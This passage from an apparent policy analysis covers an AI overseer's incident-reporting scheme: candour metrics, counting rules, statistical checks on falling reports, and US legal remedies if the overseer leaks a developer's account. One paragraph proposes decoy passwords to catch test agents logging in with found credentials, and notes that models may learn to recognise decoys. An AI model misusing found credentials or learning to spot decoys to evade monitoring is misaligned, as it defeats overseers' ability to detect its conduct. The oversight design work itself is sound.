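| Incidents the overseer learned of from any source | 12 | 15 | 14 | 12 |
| Share first learned from the developer | 75% | 80% | 71% | 50% |
| Median days from detection to report | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Share of reports that led to a repair | 35% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Enforcement cases traced to reports | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

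The share of incidents that the overseer first learned about from the developer is the best sign of candour in the table. The overseer can use the share of reports that led to a repair to judge whether it is receiving useful information and acting on it. This share needn't be high, since many near misses will repeat a lesson the developers have already learned. The number of enforcement cases should be zero unless an exception applied. To count them, the overseer needs each signing agency to disclose where its cases came from.

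The counting rules have to stay the same from one quarter to the next, or a developer could cut its total by grouping events differently. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeats of one failure count as one incident or many. The 14 cancelled bookings could be counted either way. A reasonable rule would count one incident for each cause in each test and record the number of affected organisations separately.

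Reports in this example fell by a third from the third quarter to the fourth. The developers may have improved their safeguards or run fewer tests. They may also have become more cautious after the enforcement case, even if it involved concealment. Some of the fall could be chance. If reports arrive at random at a constant rate, two quarters will differ by at least this much about one time in twelve.

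The other figures suggest that developers have become less open. The share of incidents that the overseer first learned about from developers fell to half, and the reporting delay more than doubled. If developers were just as open but had fewer incidents, that share should have stayed about the same, and they would have had no reason to take longer to report. But with only 12 incidents in the quarter, a few unusual cases could produce the same pattern, so the overseer should investigate before it accuses anyone.

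One check is to compare the rate of defined events in the developers' logs from quarter to quarter, as airlines do with flight data, but this takes a lot of data. If the true share of runs with a reportable event fell from three in a thousand to two, the overseer would need to search about 39,000 runs in each quarter to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level. That is too many for people to read, so a program would have to do the search.

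Decoys need less data. With the developers' consent, the overseer could place fake passwords for websites it runs where test agents can find them, and it would see each login directly. Suppose agents used 20 decoys in each quarter, and the developers reported 18 logins in the third quarter but 11 in the fourth. Safer agents would then explain little of the fall in reports. The developers' alert records could show whether their monitors missed the other nine fourth-quarter logins or people saw them and did not report them. The overseer would have to keep changing the decoys, because models may learn to recognise them.

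### When the overseer breaks its promise

Suppose that on day 52 an official at the overseer emails the developer's full account to a purchasing officer in another department. That officer drops the developer from a competition for a contract and forwards the email to the FTC. This breaks clauses 2 and 3. The developer will want to keep the account from being used against it, get the copies back and recover its losses. US law lets an agency promise each of these remedies only in part.

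The FTC can promise not to use the account, or any evidence it finds through the account, in its own cases. The Justice Department can do the same for the prosecutions it controls, and courts generally hold prosecutors to such promises. But neither agency can stop a state or a private plaintiff from using a leaked copy in court. Only a legislature could ban that, as Congress did for cyber incident reports in 2022.

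The overseer can promise to return documents only where federal records law allows. Papers that an agency receives in the course of its work are usually federal records, and the agency can destroy them or give them away only under rules that the National Archives approves. Before it receives any documents, the overseer should therefore decide how long it will keep each kind. Even after the overseer returns the papers, the purchasing officer will still know what she read.

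The developer has somewhat better protection against a formal release to the public. The Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide 2004 Edition* (2004) explains that the Trade Secrets Act covers at least everything in Exemption 4, the public-records exemption for confidential business information. Once an agency decides that the exemption covers a document, it can't release the document unless a statute or a valid regulation authorises it.

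Damages are possible if the agreement is a real contract. A natural form is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which federal laboratories use for joint work with companies. The overseer's parent institute, NIST, signs them regularly. *Spectrum Sciences & Software, Inc. v. United States* (U.S. Court of Federal Claims, 2011) concerned a CRADA on bomb-assembly equipment. The Air Force had repeatedly given the company's confidential information to unauthorised recipients, including competitors. According to Judge Allegra, the company said this had helped a competitor win the contract for a new conveyor system.

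The company received more than $1.2 million (Brush, 2011, *Spectrum Wins $1.2M From Air Force Over Info Release*). The law firm Seyfarth explains in *Court of Federal Claims details how to compute damages for misappropriation* that the court estimated what a willing buyer would have paid for the information. The court multiplied the number of conveyors the Air Force expected to buy by the company's bid price and a reasonable profit, then reduced the total for risk.

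It is much harder to put a dollar value on the harm from releasing embarrassing information. In another case, a contractor complained that the Marine Corps had criticised it in public and so made it harder to market trademarks for food. The court rejected the government's argument that it couldn't award damages over a CRADA that involved no payment, according to a law firm's note, Crowell & Moring's *Damages Available For Government Breach of CRADA* (2010). After the trial, Judge Firestone (2013) found in *D'Andrea Brothers LLC v. USA* that the government had broken its duty of good faith but owed no damages, because the contractor would have suffered the losses anyway. In *Research, Analysis & Development, Inc. v. The United States*, the government had published a summary of a company's confidential technology in a trade publication, but the company recovered nothing because it couldn't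 prove what the disclosure had cost.

The developer in the example could easily have the same problem. If the purchasing officer would have chosen a cheaper rival anyway, the leak caused no loss that a court could measure. A fixed payment for each breach would avoid the need to prove a loss, but the overseer would probably have to set money aside for it. Federal law generally bars agencies from promising money that Congress hasn't provided, so the overseer can't offer to cover whatever the developer loses.

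A developer may also be able to sue without a contract. In *Jerome Stevens Pharm. v. FDA* (2005), the D.C. Circuit said that the US Food and Drug Administration had posted a drug company's trade secrets on its website, and held that the government's usual exceptions to liability didn't block the company's claims. Route Fifty's *Another View* (2005) adds that the company still had to prove its losses at trial. A company might also argue that the government has taken its property without compensation, but Serebrov (2024), in *US FDA’s trade secret disclosure still a live legal question*, reported that the Court of Federal Claims had not yet decided whether that argument applies to leaked secrets.

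In *Demodulation, Inc. v. United States*, the parties argued over whether the two people who signed confidentiality agreements had authority to bind the government. A developer should therefore get written proof of that authority from every agency that signs. It should also reject any clause that disclaims enforceable rights, because such a clause could leave it without grounds to sue.

Even a successful case takes years. Spectrum's began in 2004 and led to an award in 2011. In that time, an AI developer would have replaced the leaked model many times. The right to pause voluntary disclosures is probably the developer's most useful remedy, because it works immediately, requires no court, and deprives the overseer of information it wants. The pause should not cover notices to affected organisations or warnings of imminent danger, since the shipping company shouldn't lose its warning because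 of an official's email.
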